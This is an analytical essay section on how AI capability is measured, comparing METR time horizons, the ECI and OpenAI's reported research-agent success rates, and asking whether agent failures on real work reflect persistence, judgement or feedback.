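More data wouldn't solve every problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability or almost none. METR's scale has an example between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for models. If the ECI measured the same ability, models should have gained far fewer than five points each time their horizon doubled within that range. Neither points nor hours are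 units of intelligence, so converting one into the other can't show that a model with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent.

The ECI may also be less general than its name suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers have targeted these fields, partly because such checks make reinforcement learning easier, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. If the ECI and METR's tasks both consist largely of work that a program can check, their agreement may only show that models are getting better at such work.

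### Research tasks at OpenAI

Most jobs include much work that no program can grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how coding agents performed on tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

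The company published an update in November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work made a large difference. (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the second and fourth figures below.)

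| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

In October, agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one, and 54 points lower on writing serving code than on monitoring training runs. The comparison is imperfect because some kinds of work may also involve longer tasks, but it suggests that length is far from the main reason real work is hard for agents.

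People find it hard to monitor something for long. Mackworth's observers began to miss signals after half an hour, whereas OpenAI's agents do better at watching a training run than at any other kind of work in the table. An agent doesn't get bored, and a simple loop can prompt it to check the run every few minutes. But watching a run usually involves few dependent steps until something goes wrong, so a high score is only weak evidence that an agent can stay on a goal.

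### Nine hours or sixteen minutes

Naam estimated 80% horizons for real work from OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do outside benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

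A rough calculation shows how agents can have a 16-minute horizon and still complete nearly half of all tasks that take two to four hours. It assumes that success follows a curve of METR's type and that every task in a group has the length at the middle of the group's range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the first group and 5 hours 39 minutes for the second. The success rates then imply these horizons.

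| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changes, because the curve flattens as success on the longer tasks catches up with success on the shorter ones. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 80% figures are far outside the two groups of tasks, so small changes in the success rates would move them a lot, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But if the curve is roughly right, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. That would be strange if agents failed longer tasks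 only because small errors had more time to add up.

Naam's estimate already includes some adjustments in the agents' favour. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty about these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

A more important objection is that OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so they may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's testers would. Naam replies, correctly, that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but dividing them by ten leaves factors of only 3.3 and 4.1. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that is about seven and nine months of progress. How much of this correction applies depends on whose working time OpenAI estimated.

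The mix of tasks also changes. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, their overall success rate would be 52% when researchers gave them equal numbers of each, and 68% when four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. But researchers who trust their agents more may also hand over harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is and could explain some of the slow growth that Naam found.

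Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests is harder to justify if the aim is to measure general intelligence. An impossible request is unfair to any worker, but most jobs involve working out what a colleague means. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a new model, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. If he is right, excluding ambiguous requests would remove some of the best evidence of what the model lacks.

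Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The sample is small, and these researchers work for the company that makes the model. But a researcher who can check results quickly and run several agents at once may gain a great deal from agents that fail half the time.

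### Tasks without an answer key

METR has acknowledged for some time that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Some of these differences matter for goal coherence. An agent running a shop has limited cash and can be set back by a single bad payment, so it could keep to its goal on METR's tasks with much less care than it would need in the shop.

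The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

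The same summary also reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is in tension with the finding that no design was useful, although a design can meet a minimum standard without anybody wanting to run it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and said that understanding it would take much more research. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Lee had pointed out one reason in April, which is that people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

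OpenAI's researchers describe similar weaknesses in their agents. According to TechRadar, these include poor research judgement, poorly planned experiments and work that looks finished but contains mistakes that people have to correct. Infobae reports that some also think the agents lack "research taste", a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

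In mathematics, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in September 2026. These are research-level problems hard enough to occupy specialists for days.

If we measured these problems by how long they take people, the model would seem to have a horizon of several days, compared with Naam's 16 minutes for research at the company that built it. Both figures could be correct, because they would describe the same ability to keep working on different kinds of task. The longer one is for problems with a definite answer, and the shorter one is for whatever a colleague needs.

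### Persistence, judgement or feedback

Persistence alone can't explain this contrast. Scoring a philosophical argument is quick and takes few dependent steps, so a model that does it badly isn't failing because it lost track of its goal. A hard mathematical problem usually requires a long chain of reasoning in which one uncorrected mistake can ruin the answer. Models that can sustain such a chain have at least some goal coherence, though a single proof requires less of it than a year in the shop.

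The human interventions that OpenAI counts could show how much persistence matters in longer work. If a researcher only has to remind the agent of something it was told at the start, much as a tone helped patients with the Hotel Task, that would point to a loss of goal coherence. If the researcher has to explain that an experiment wouldn't answer the question, the agent lacks judgement. If she has to supply the result of a test the agent couldn't run, it lacks feedback. Each of these counts as one intervention, so the number of interventions alone can't show how much persistence matters.

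Even when we know exactly how an agent failed, it can be hard to tell why. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks in a simulated world of e-mails, calendars, receipts and chats. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5% of cases, agents failed to take account of the need to collect a child from school. This resembles goal neglect, but it could also be poor judgement about which facts in a calendar matter. Asking the agent beforehand to list everything that might conflict with its plan would help separate the two. If the agent listed the pick-up and still ignored it, the problem would be neglect.

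Judgement and feedback are harder to separate because people need judgement most where feedback is slow or unclear. A programmer can run the tests, but a scientist choosing a research topic may wait five years to learn whether it was a good choice. Feedback also matters during training, because reinforcement learning works best when developers can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Models therefore get far more useful practice at proofs and programs than at choosing research topics. This may largely explain why today's models have poor judgement. If so, their judgement could improve quickly once developers find a reliable way to score it.

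Even then, it would be unclear how general the models' intelligence is. By Chollet's definition, a system that needs a vast amount of scored practice for each new kind of work is less intelligent than one that learns from a few examples. METR could test whether a model can learn from a few examples by giving it staff comments on five of its designs and asking for a sixth. Five sets of comments would probably teach a new employee a lot about what her colleagues want. If the model's sixth design were clearly better, the model had mainly lacked feedback. If the sixth were no better than the first, a longer time horizon or a better memory probably wouldn't help.
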